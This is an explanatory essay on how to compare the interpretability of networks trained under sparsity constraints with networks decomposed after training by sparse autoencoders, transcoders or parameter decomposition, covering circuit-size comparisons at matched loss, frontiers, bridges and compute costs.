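# How to compare the interpretability of networks trained in parts and networks decomposed after training

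## Designed and recovered decompositions

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights, which determine how each layer affects the next. Running the network on an input produces these numbers, called activations, and a neuron is one position in a layer's list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behavior from its weights and activations, so they need parts small enough to understand.

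Researchers can get such parts by training the network under a constraint meant to make its own parts readable, which gives a designed decomposition. They can also train the network in the ordinary way and then find parts in it, or fit parts to it, which gives a recovered decomposition. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each token. Both kinds of layer read from and write to a shared list of activations, the residual stream.

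### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are the obvious candidates for parts, and they work well in some vision models, where a neuron may respond only to curves. Such neurons are rare in language models. Most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A weight between two polysemantic neurons is hard to interpret because nobody can tell which of their meanings it links.

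The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out on very small networks. It holds that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. Each feature i has a direction w_i, and the activation vector is the sum of the active ones, h = Σ f_i w_i, where f_i is the strength of feature i. Projecting h onto a unit-length direction w_j gives

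f_j + Σ_{i≠j} f_i (w_i · w_j).

The second term is interference from the other features. It is zero if all directions are perpendicular, but an n-dimensional space can hold only n perpendicular directions. It can hold exponentially many *almost* perpendicular ones, and if features are sparse (absent from most inputs), they rarely interfere.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, an active feature of strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbor and about −0.81 to the readings of the other two. The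 ReLU removes the negative interference, and a learned offset can reduce the positive interference. In another experiment, networks with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of 100 features. As the features became sparser, the neurons went from representing one feature each to representing many.

It is less certain that this happens in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, still classes superposition as a hypothesis and cites work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for every feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that rotation alone can also produce them. If perpendicular feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to several features even though the network has room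 to represent them all separately. Some of the apparent mixing is also an artifact of language. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) found that neurons overlap more on one word with two meanings, such as "bank", than on two words with one meaning. A count of polysemantic neurons therefore probably overstates how much compression there is to undo.

Elhage and colleagues already named both responses: build models that have no superposition, or work out afterwards which directions correspond to features.

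### Parts recovered after training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers fit to the activations of one layer. Its encoder E turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z = E(h), and its decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. Training minimizes

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and its column in the decoder is the direction of that feature. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries. The result depends on more than the network underneath: according to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features.

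A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, again through a long list of mostly zero features. Because it approximates a step of the network's computation, including the nonlinear function, rather than describing a state of the network, it is more useful than an SAE for tracing how one feature leads to another. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.

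Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights rather than its activations. One common form writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components, W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A selector trained alongside the components picks the few that a given input needs. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) covers a decomposition of the 72 attention and MLP weight matrices of GPT-2 Small into 6,144 components each, or 442,368 in all. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that takes less compute. It factors each matrix into two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB, without training a separate replacement network.

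### Parts designed in during training

In a weight-sparse transformer, most weights are exactly zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with fully dense models and gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, about one in a thousand remained. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them. The models also had a milder limit on activations, with one in four nonzero.

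TopK language models put the limit on activations alone. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, took a standard transformer and, in all but the last two layers, let only the 64 largest activations through at each token:

y_i = f(x_i) if x_i is among the k largest entries, and 0 otherwise.

They phased in the limit over the first fifth of training. The hidden state of such a layer has the same form as an SAE's feature list, but the next layer computes directly from it.

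In a concept-bottleneck model, people choose the parts in advance. An encoder g maps the input to a list of named concepts, such as shape, color, size and texture, and a predictor f computes the answer from that list alone. No one has to work out the names after training, but the predictor can't use anything the list omits. Hybrid versions therefore add a side channel of unnamed activations, which recovers accuracy but also lets information bypass the named concepts.

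*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey presented at ACL 2026, separates the two families by calling a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path that computes the output, so that changing them changes the output directly. The survey counts the hybrids as intrinsic, though with some loss of fidelity.

The neurons of a dense model, an ordinary network in which nearly all weights are nonzero, also lie on the computing path, so the criterion relies heavily on the word "interpretable", even though interpretability is what is being compared. A transcoder's features lie on the path too once someone splices the transcoder into the network, but the path then belongs to the altered network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also trained a weight-sparse model together with "bridges", small learned maps that translate between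 its activations and those of an existing dense model. The sparse model's parts are both a designed decomposition of the sparse model and a recovered decomposition of the dense model, which they can describe incorrectly.

### Loss, circuits and ablation

The usual measure of how well a language model performs is its cross-entropy loss (CE), the average surprise at the true next token:

CE = −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

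The unit is the nat, and lower is better. Many papers give perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of CE.

A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behavior. One of the circuits that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues traced has 12 parts and 9 connections and closes a Python string with the matching quotation mark. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening mark, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A later attention head uses the presence signal to find the opening mark and copies the type signal to the position where the string has to close.

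Researchers check a circuit by ablation, which means switching off parts of the network by setting their activations to zero or to their average values. They ablate everything outside the circuit to test whether the circuit is sufficient for the behavior, and ablate only the circuit to test whether it is necessary.

### The asymmetry of error

A recovered decomposition leaves the network as good as it was and describes it with error. The standard measure is the replacement error, the rise in CE when the decomposition takes the place of what it describes:

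replacement error = CE(network with replacement) − CE(original network).

Replacing parts of a network with their reconstructions can change its predictions substantially. Barez and colleagues report an experiment in which cross-layer transcoder reconstructions replaced all the MLP outputs in an 18-layer transformer. The altered network's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

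A designed decomposition has a replacement error of zero, since the parts are the network. The cost shows up elsewhere, in how much worse the constrained network is than an ordinary one:

constraint gap = CE(constrained network) − CE(ordinary network).

In Takahashi and colleagues' largest model, the TopK limit raised validation perplexity from 9.33 to 11.63, an increase of 0.22 nats in loss. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64.1% to 32.6%. Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences in benchmark accuracy as "just a few points", which is fair for some of the benchmarks but not for ARC-Easy.

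The constraint gap and the replacement error are both measured in nats, but equal values have different consequences. A network with a constraint gap of 0.2 nats is somewhat weaker, but every step of its computation can be inspected. If the replacement error is 0.2 nats, the description misses part of what a stronger network does, and that part may be the behavior someone wanted to explain.

Zero replacement error does not guarantee that the parts are readable. The softmax linear unit, an early designed method, multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax weight across the layer, so that a few strong neurons dominate. This made more neurons readable, but Barez and colleagues recount that the suppressed neurons still carried many features at low amplitude, which a later normalization step could amplify again. The zero error also applies only to the whole network. A circuit cut out of a designed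 network is a partial description and has its own error.

The asymmetry also affects how to interpret a missing feature. Takahashi and colleagues argue that if an SAE has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, either the SAE failed to find it or the language model never represented it as a distinct pattern, and that it is hard to tell which. A designed network has no fitted dictionary that could miss the feature, but the constraint may have kept the network from learning it. In that case, its absence is not evidence about ordinary models.

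This last point is the main difficulty for any comparison, because the two decompositions describe different networks. If the designed decomposition yields smaller circuits, the constrained network may have learned a simpler way to do the task. Alternatively, the two networks may work alike, and the method used to decompose the ordinary network may have divided it badly.

The measuring procedure itself can also produce a difference. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues ablate a part by freezing it at its average over the whole training distribution, whereas Yan and colleagues freeze it at its average over examples of the task. With the task average, an ablated part still supplies whatever is constant across the task, so a circuit can leave that part out and still pass. To avoid another such effect, Yan and colleagues generally compare circuits only between replacements whose CE before any pruning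 differs by at most 0.001, since otherwise each circuit's score refers to a different starting computation.

### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

The best-known result for weight-sparse transformers compares designed parts with the raw neurons of a dense model. The sparse models had circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model of similar loss. This shows that the sparsity constraint helps compared with leaving a dense model undecomposed. It doesn't show whether the constraint is better than decomposing a dense model after training, because nobody applied an SAE or a transcoder to the dense model in that test.

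Comparing designed parts with recovered parts is meant to show which route to take, and it faces all the difficulties above at once. Yan and colleagues made such a comparison, but only for replacements of a full model, because weight-sparse training produces an entire network, not a substitute for a single matrix. They also switched off the activation limit that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had used, so their result applies only to weight sparsity. Fitting the same SAE to both networks would help separate the effect of the network from that of the decomposition.

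Comparing recovered parts with raw neurons removes the largest confounder, because both describe the same network. The early case for SAEs was that their features looked more like single concepts than neurons did. The size of this advantage depends on how hard the neurons are to interpret, and some recent work finds the neurons of ordinary MLPs fairly readable without decomposition.

A score for a designed or recovered decomposition means little without the score of a random control, a decomposition in which nothing was learned. Shi and colleagues cite sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which still scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. For a designed network, a matching control would be an untrained network with the same sparsity. This control suits scores for the readability of single parts but not circuit size, because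 an untrained network cannot do the task.

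## Matching the two networks on task performance

A network can have simpler circuits just because it does less. An extreme example is a language model that consists of a single table of the probabilities that one token follows another. Every entry would be readable, but the model would be useless for almost everything. Milder cases are harder to notice. Suppose the next token in a Python program depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string. A capable model looks up the line that created the variable, whereas a weaker one may rely on the variable's name, which takes fewer parts. The weaker model may also have fewer other skills that share the same neurons, so the parts it uses can look cleaner.

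A constraint on training usually lowers performance somewhat. Comparing a constrained network with an ordinary one of the same size therefore mixes the effect of the constraint on interpretability with the effect of lower performance. To avoid this, researchers usually compare networks with the same pretraining loss, meaning the same average cross-entropy on text like their training data.

### The matched-loss experiment

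Gao and colleagues made the best-known comparison of this kind using their weight-sparse transformers. Most of their models have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. They trained the models on Python code generated by language models, with 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive programs and 25 billion closer to ordinary code.

Each training step keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. The fraction kept is the same for every matrix, and the rule also covers biases and token embeddings. The number of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Gradients stay dense, so a weight at zero still receives updates and can return if it grows large enough. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, which reduces the number of neurons that stop responding to any input. One component stays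 dense, a table of the kind described above that adds a score for each next token based only on the current one, so the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks to measure circuits, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply it is nested. In another, it has to continue a variable name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable started as a set or a string. Other tasks depend on whether a loop began with "for" or "while", or require the model to copy the right variable name into a class definition.

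They then look for the smallest part of the model that can still do the task. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a channel that a layer reads from or writes to in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node i gets a mask parameter τ_i between −1 and 1, and its activation x_i becomes

x_i if τ_i > 0, and the mean of x_i over the pretraining data otherwise.

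The same mask applies to every prompt and every token position. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimize

task CE + c · (number of nodes kept),

where c sets the price of a node. The on/off step has no useful slope, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when it computes gradients. A search over the number of nodes then finds the point where the circuit just reaches the target loss, which is 0.15 nats unless Gao and colleagues state otherwise. At that loss, the circuit gives the right token a typical probability of e^−0.15, or about 86%. A coin flip between two answers would score 0.69 nats. Pruned models are often badly calibrated, so the procedure also rescales and shifts their output scores. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is a principled step in general.

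Pruning gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit, because a better search might find a smaller one. Gao and colleagues therefore retune the pruning settings for every combination of model and task, using 32 rounds of 8 pruning runs each. The circuits are generally poor in the first rounds and much better by the end. If they had tuned the settings on sparse models and reused them on dense ones, the dense circuits could have come out too large only because the search was worse. Tuning both equally removes this bias against dense models, but the bound may still be tighter for one network than for the other.

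The final measure is the geometric mean of the number of edges E_t over the 20 tasks:

circuit size = (E_1 · E_2 · … · E_20)^(1/20).

Halving the size of any task's circuit has the same effect on the geometric mean, whereas one task with a huge circuit could dominate an ordinary average.

At comparable pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's, and this ratio held across a range of target losses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found smaller circuits on two of three natural-language tasks and a mixed result on the third.

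The dense circuits consisted of the model's own neurons and channels, so a good recovered decomposition might reduce the factor of 16. Part of the gap also comes from counting edges. In a dense matrix, nearly every surviving input node has an edge to every surviving output node, so a circuit with the same number of nodes would have more edges in the dense model.

### Choosing the dense baseline

To bring two networks to the same loss, one can train a smaller dense model to completion, stop a larger dense model early, or widen the constrained model until it catches up. The choice of method can change the result of the interpretability comparison.

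In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in the Pythia models, a family of ordinary language models with snapshots saved throughout training. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four simple tasks, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". By the end of training, all but the weakest model performed these tasks about equally well, but larger models tended to have circuits with more nodes. The correlation between model size and the average number of nodes was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. The nodes were whole attention heads and MLPs, so the pattern may not hold exactly for single neurons. Still, it suggests that a small dense baseline will tend to have smaller circuits than a large one, which would shrink the constrained network's apparent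 advantage.

Stopping a large dense model early gives a less predictable baseline. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit size could fluctuate considerably during training even while the model used the same algorithm. In the 160-million-parameter model, for example, the attention head that did most to continue sequences such as days of the week lost this role late in training, and another head took over at about the same time. A circuit from a single snapshot may therefore be unusually large or small for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

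Training length may also systematically affect circuit size. Gao and colleagues report that training their sparse models on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. If dense models behave the same way, a large model stopped early has more parts than a small one but has had less time to develop elaborate circuits, and it is hard to say which difference would matter more. Closing the gap in loss by training the constrained network for longer may also enlarge its circuits, while widening the network instead need not.

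Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured how much extra width a constraint requires. They trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories. In the constrained models, only the K most active neurons of each MLP pass on a signal. The width multiplier M is the number of neurons in an MLP divided by the number of residual channels. The validation loss L roughly followed

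L = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015.

To keep the loss L constant while the number of active neurons K falls, the MLP width M has to grow in proportion to K^−0.4. Cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 thus requires an MLP about 2.3 times wider. The increase is larger when starting from no limit, since the paper's main constrained model has an MLP eight times as wide as that of the dense model with the same loss.

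They also scored neurons for readability against three different dense models. A language model wrote a description of each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether the neuron was active on other examples. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| Model | Width multiplier M | Active neurons per MLP | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 1 | no limit | 0.565 |
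| Dense, same loss as constrained model | 4 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as constrained model | 32 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Constrained | 32 | 8 | 0.866 |

The constrained model scores 43% higher than the dense model with equal loss and 30% higher than the dense model with equal width. When scores are measured from the guessing level, which is a more sensible zero, its score is 3.5 times the loss-matched model's and 2.2 times the width-matched model's. Only matching on width isolates the effect of limiting active neurons in a given architecture. Matching on loss is closer to the practical choice between two equally able models.

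The dense scores also tend to rise with width, although their confidence intervals overlap. If this trend is real, a weaker dense baseline makes the constrained network look better on the readability of single neurons. But the results from Pythia suggest that a smaller dense baseline makes it look worse on circuit size, so no single correction for an unmatched comparison would work for both measures.

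It is also possible to start from a trained dense model and hold its loss nearly fixed while adding the constraint. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention. In their version, a gate either opens or closes each attention edge, the link through which one token receives information from another. Further training solves

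minimize the expected number of open edges, subject to CE ≤ τ,

where τ is a target close to the original model's loss. An automatic weight on the loss rises when CE is above the target and falls when it is below, so the pressure toward sparsity increases only as far as performance allows.

GPT-2's original loss was 3.48 and its target was 3.50, while OLMo-7B's were 2.25 and 2.29. Both trained models ended within 0.01 of their targets, with only 0.22% and 0.44% of attention edges open. Circuits for individual tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. Draye and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation for each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuits, so the dense baseline had the same chance to yield a small circuit.

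This method avoids the choice between a small dense model and a large one stopped early, because it starts from the dense model. It also shows that a model can meet a sparsity constraint with very little increase in loss. But the constraint applies only to attention, and the MLPs remain as hard to interpret as before. The factor of 100 is a best case and refers to connections between whole heads and MLPs, so it isn't comparable with the factor of 16 for connections between single neurons and channels.

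### Equal loss and unequal skills

CE is an average over tokens of every kind. If a fraction p_s of the tokens depends on skill s, then

CE = Σ p_s · CE_s,

where CE_s is the average loss on those tokens. Two networks can have the same total and quite different terms. If one token in a thousand depends on tracking the type of a variable, a network that is a full nat worse at it loses only 0.001 nats overall. A slight improvement on common words would hide the difference.

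Within one family of ordinary models, loss is a good guide to what a network can do. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied training snapshots of OPT models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Models with equal perplexity made similar predictions whatever their size, and perplexity strongly predicted accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks. But these models were all dense and trained on the same data. Constraining a network's weights or activations might change which skills it acquires first.

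Two networks that predict text equally well can still differ on particular tasks, as comparisons of mixture-of-experts and dense models show. The MLPs in a mixture-of-experts model consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) reports that, at equal validation perplexity, these models did better than dense models on world-knowledge questions and about equally well on reasoning. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports that pretraining loss predicts performance on most other tasks well at every level of sparsity, but that on some tasks sparser models do worse than denser ones with similar loss. The suggested reason is that sparser models do less computation per token.

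Mixture models aren't weight-sparse in the sense used here, since nearly all weights inside each expert are nonzero. The evidence on actual weight sparsity is more reassuring, but it comes from a much milder constraint than keeping one weight in a thousand. *The Journey Matters* (2025) compares a model with 1.14 billion parameters and half its weights at zero with a dense model whose parameter count equaled the sparse model's average count over training. The two models averaged 42.42% and 42.45%, respectively, on four reasoning and commonsense benchmarks.

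Gao and colleagues compared the losses of two of their own models, one sparse and one dense, on individual tokens. The losses were strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points, so broadly the same tokens are hard for the sparse and dense models. This is good evidence that the sparse model does not learn something entirely different from the dense one. It is weaker evidence about the 20 tasks, because a difference on a few rare constructions would barely affect a correlation over all tokens.

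Circuit comparisons therefore benefit from matching the two networks' performance on each task as well. The pruning target partly does this. Every circuit in the 16-fold comparison had to reach the same task loss, so no circuit could be small just because it did the task badly. But the same target can require one circuit to preserve more of its full model's ability than the other. Suppose the complete dense model has a task loss of 0.01 and the complete sparse model has a loss of 0.10. With a target of 0.15, the dense circuit can lose much of the dense model's ability, while the sparse circuit has to preserve nearly all of the sparse model's.

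Other researchers set the target relative to the complete model. Tigges and colleagues require a circuit to retain 80% of the model's performance, and Draye and colleagues require 90% of its preference for the right answer. A relative target measures each network against its own performance, but it sets a lower bar for a weaker network. If the two complete networks perform equally well, the fixed and relative targets nearly coincide and the choice matters much less. A comparison should therefore report the task loss of both complete networks alongside the circuit sizes.

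A stricter option is to compare circuits only on examples that both networks get right. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, did this with transformers that predict the next step of a simple logical proof. They trained a dense model and models with 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of their weights at zero, all on five billion tokens, but the models still differed in accuracy. When they varied the format of the training problems more, accuracy after this stage fell, especially in the model with 75% of its weights at zero. For their main comparison of dense and sparse circuits, they used versions trained further with reinforcement learning, partly because these versions solved more of the same problems.

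Comparing the networks only on problems they both solve ensures that both circuits account for correct behavior on the same inputs. But this excludes the problems that only the stronger network can solve, which may be the ones that need a complicated circuit. The result then applies only to the easier part of the task.

### Frontiers instead of single points

A single ratio such as 16 also depends on where one chooses to match. Two different curves help to avoid this. The curve for one network shows how its circuits grow as the target loss on the task falls. The curve for a family of networks shows how circuit size changes with pretraining loss, at a fixed task target. The family curve is a frontier:

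S(L) = the smallest average circuit size among networks in the family with pretraining loss at most L.

One method is better than another over a range of losses if its S(L) is lower throughout that range. If the curves cross, neither method is better overall, and a comparison at a single loss can favor either one, depending on the L chosen.

The choice of pruning target can change an ordering in this way. Sheng and Fu compared circuit sizes in models that had started reinforcement learning from three separately trained models. One had been trained on a full curriculum, one only on proofs that use a single rule, and one only on proofs that combine several rules. Sheng and Fu kept the ranking of the nodes fixed and varied only the permitted loss after pruning, from 0.04 to 0.20. The order of the three conditions by circuit size changed between 0.04 and 0.08. The conditions were different starting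 points for training, not dense and sparse networks, but a dense-versus-sparse ordering found at one target could also change at another. It is therefore an important strength of the 16-fold result that it holds over a range of targets.

Gao and colleagues also traced the frontier for a family of sparse models. They separately varied the number of nonzero weights and the total number of parameters, changing the total by adjusting the width with the number of layers fixed. When the total was fixed, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but higher pretraining loss, so changing sparsity alone moved the models along the frontier. When the number of nonzero weights was fixed, wider models had both smaller circuits and lower loss, so increasing the width improved the frontier.

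The reason is that a wider network has more places to put the same number of weights. Specifying which weights are nonzero takes on the order of

L₀ · log N bits,

where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights and N the total number of parameters. A larger N thus gives training more possible wiring patterns to choose from, while each neuron has fewer connections on average. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that bigger and sparser models became more capable while their circuits became simpler. The sweeps separate the two changes: the gain in capability comes from size, and extra sparsity at a fixed size works against it.

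A third sweep varied the limit on activations. Adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity helped, but tightening the limit eventually made models worse on the frontier. Training on more tokens didn't generally improve the frontier, since the lower loss came with larger circuits. A designed decomposition therefore needs tuning just as a recovered one does, and it would be unfair to compare against one with a badly chosen sparsity level.

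The frontier so far covers only small models. Gao and colleagues could not preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in late 2026. Below some loss there is no constrained network to compare, so the 16-fold ratio can't be extended to frontier language models. Width also takes a lot of compute, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also warn that numbers from different plots are hard to compare because they ran many experiments with slightly different settings. For a fair comparison of two methods, both frontiers would need to be measured under one protocol.

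Placing a recovered decomposition on the same plot also requires choosing which loss to use. If the circuit consists of transcoder features, the loss should include the replacement error, because the circuit runs in the network with the transcoder in place. Plotting the small circuit's size against the original network's loss would credit the decomposition with performance it doesn't explain. Varying the number of features and the number active at once would then trace a frontier for the recovered decomposition, which one could compare with the frontier for designed networks.

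### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Equal performance isn't enough to establish that two separately trained networks share a mechanism, since they may solve a task in different ways. Sheng and Fu compared the most important groups of connections in their dense model and their 75% sparse model, on problems that both solved. The overlap was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.155 for a random selection weighted by importance. This doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, because similar algorithms can use different components.

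Gao and colleagues address this by training a sparse model to follow a particular dense model, using bridges that translate between their activations. Before each attention layer and each MLP, an encoder f_i maps the dense model's activations h_i to the sparse model's activations s_i, and a decoder g_i maps them back. The encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest entries, and the decoder is linear. Each bridge resembles an SAE whose features are also the sparse model's activations.

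Besides the usual language-modeling loss, training uses three terms. The first makes the translations accurate in both directions:

Σ [NMSE(f_i(h_i), s_i) + NMSE(g_i(s_i), h_i)],

where NMSE is the squared error after normalization. The other two test the translations in use. Let y be the dense model's output probabilities, and let S_i and D_i stand for the rest of the sparse and dense models from position i onward. The terms are

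Σ KL(y, S_i(f_i(h_i))) and Σ KL(y, D_i(g_i(s_i))),

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the first sum, the computation starts in the dense model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the sparse model. In the second it runs the other way. Both have to end with the dense model's predictions.

This is a much stronger requirement than equal average loss. The hybrid networks have to reproduce the dense model's probabilities token by token, and the intermediate activations have to be good enough for the other network to continue from them. However, training covers only hybrids that switch once. If each of L layers can be sparse or dense, there are 2^L combinations, and good performance with one switch doesn't guarantee good performance with many.

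Gao and colleagues tested bridges in two steering experiments on a 4-layer dense model, pairing it with a different 4-layer sparse model in each. They found a circuit in the sparse model, hand-picked a channel that seemed important and understandable, and calculated how its activation differed between two versions of a prompt. The bridge converted this difference into a change to the dense model's activations, which they added at strengths from 0 (no intervention) to 1 (the full difference).

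The first experiment used a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote, and the researchers shifted the channel toward its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. The second experiment used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with words such as "if" or "while", which should end in a colon. On a line ending in "return True", the researchers shifted the channel toward its value for "while True". The dense model became more likely to produce a colon instead of a new line, but the effect was weaker.

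The results show that a readable channel in the sparse model can identify a direction in the dense model that affects the answer as expected. They don't show that the dense model computes the quote type or line type by the same steps as the sparse circuit, because many mechanisms could use the same information, and changing it would alter the answer in all of them. Two hand-picked channels are also too few to estimate how often the translation works. A stronger test would change several steps of a sparse circuit in turn and check whether the dense model responds to each change as expected from the circuit.

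If bridges pass such tests, the sparse model would no longer have to match a frontier model in general ability, which is out of reach given the compute that sparse models currently require. Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged model on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. The bridged model would then need to follow the dense model closely only on those inputs, and its circuits would explain a network that people use.

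## The cost of constrained training and of decomposition afterwards

A constrained network may need far more training compute than a dense one to reach the same loss. Decomposing a network after training also takes compute, and it leaves part of the network unexplained. Researchers often measure both drawbacks in nats, but improving by a tenth of a nat takes far more compute for a strong model than for a weak one, so training compute is a better common unit.

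### Converting loss into compute

The loss of ordinary language models falls with training compute C roughly along the curve

L = E + A · C^(−α).

E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. A sets the size of the reducible loss, and α sets how fast that loss shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate all three by training dense models at several compute budgets and fitting the curve to their losses.

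Suppose a constrained model reaches the loss L_c with a budget that takes a dense model to the lower loss L_d. The dense curve also gives the smaller budget at which a dense model would reach L_c. Dividing the first budget by the second gives the compute multiplier:

m = ((L_c − E) / (L_d − E))^(1/α).

With illustrative values of E = 1.7, L_d = 3.0 and L_c = 3.1, the ratio in the brackets is 1.4/1.3, or about 1.077. If α is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.077^20, or about 4.4. If α is 0.15, it is about 1.6. The same gap of 0.1 nats can therefore mean that about three quarters of the compute is wasted, or about two fifths, so a gap in nats is a poor measure of wasted compute without a fitted dense curve.

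The multiplier also depends on where the models are on the curve. With α = 0.15, a gap of 0.1 nats gives a multiplier of 1.6 when the dense loss is 3.0 and 6.8 when it is 2.0. A constraint that always adds the same number of nats therefore has a larger multiplier as models improve. For the multiplier to stay constant, the gap has to shrink in proportion to L_d − E.

The formula gives how much less compute a dense model would need to reach the constrained model's loss. How much more compute the constrained model would need to reach a loss of 3.0 depends on its own curve. The two answers agree if the curves differ only in A. If the constraint raises E, the constrained model can't reach some losses however much compute it uses, even if the multiplier looks modest for small models.

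### Replacement error as lost compute

The same conversion works for a recovered decomposition. If the network has loss L_0 on its own and L_r with the decomposition in place, the share of its training compute that the replacement preserves is

((L_0 − E) / (L_r − E))^(1/α).

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) made such an estimate for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of activations from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

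They preferred this measure to an older one, the share of the loss recovered:

(CE with activations at zero − CE with SAE) / (CE with activations at zero − original CE).

The same SAE scores 98.2% when the baseline is the model with its residual stream set to zero. That baseline ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the lost performance. The compute estimate, however, depends on the fitted curve. A tenfold reduction in compute corresponds to a 12% rise in L − E if α is 0.05, and to a 41% rise if α is 0.15.

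As with gaps in nats, equal factors mean different things for the two kinds of decomposition. A factor of 10 for a designed network means its developer uses ten times as much compute, whereas nobody has to do so because of an SAE, so it would be wrong to add the two factors. The GPT-4 estimate also covers only one layer, and errors can accumulate when replacements cover many layers.

Reducing the replacement error takes compute. For GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE with n features needed to converge grew as about n^0.65. The work per token is roughly proportional to n, so the total grows as about n^1.65, and doubling the number of features about triples the compute. Larger language models also needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error, so decomposition takes more compute as the model grows.

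### Weight-sparse transformers

Weight sparsity requires the most extra compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. They see considerable room for improvement, since many neurons stop working during training and the method probably doesn't search wiring patterns well. But much of the inefficiency comes from hardware.

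A modern GPU does most of its arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100 they perform about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The chip supplies them with data by copying contiguous blocks of each matrix from memory. In a weight-sparse transformer the nonzero weights can be anywhere in a matrix, a pattern called unstructured sparsity. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 contains about 33 nonzero weights and more than 32,000 zeros, so the tensor cores spend nearly all their time multiplying by zero.

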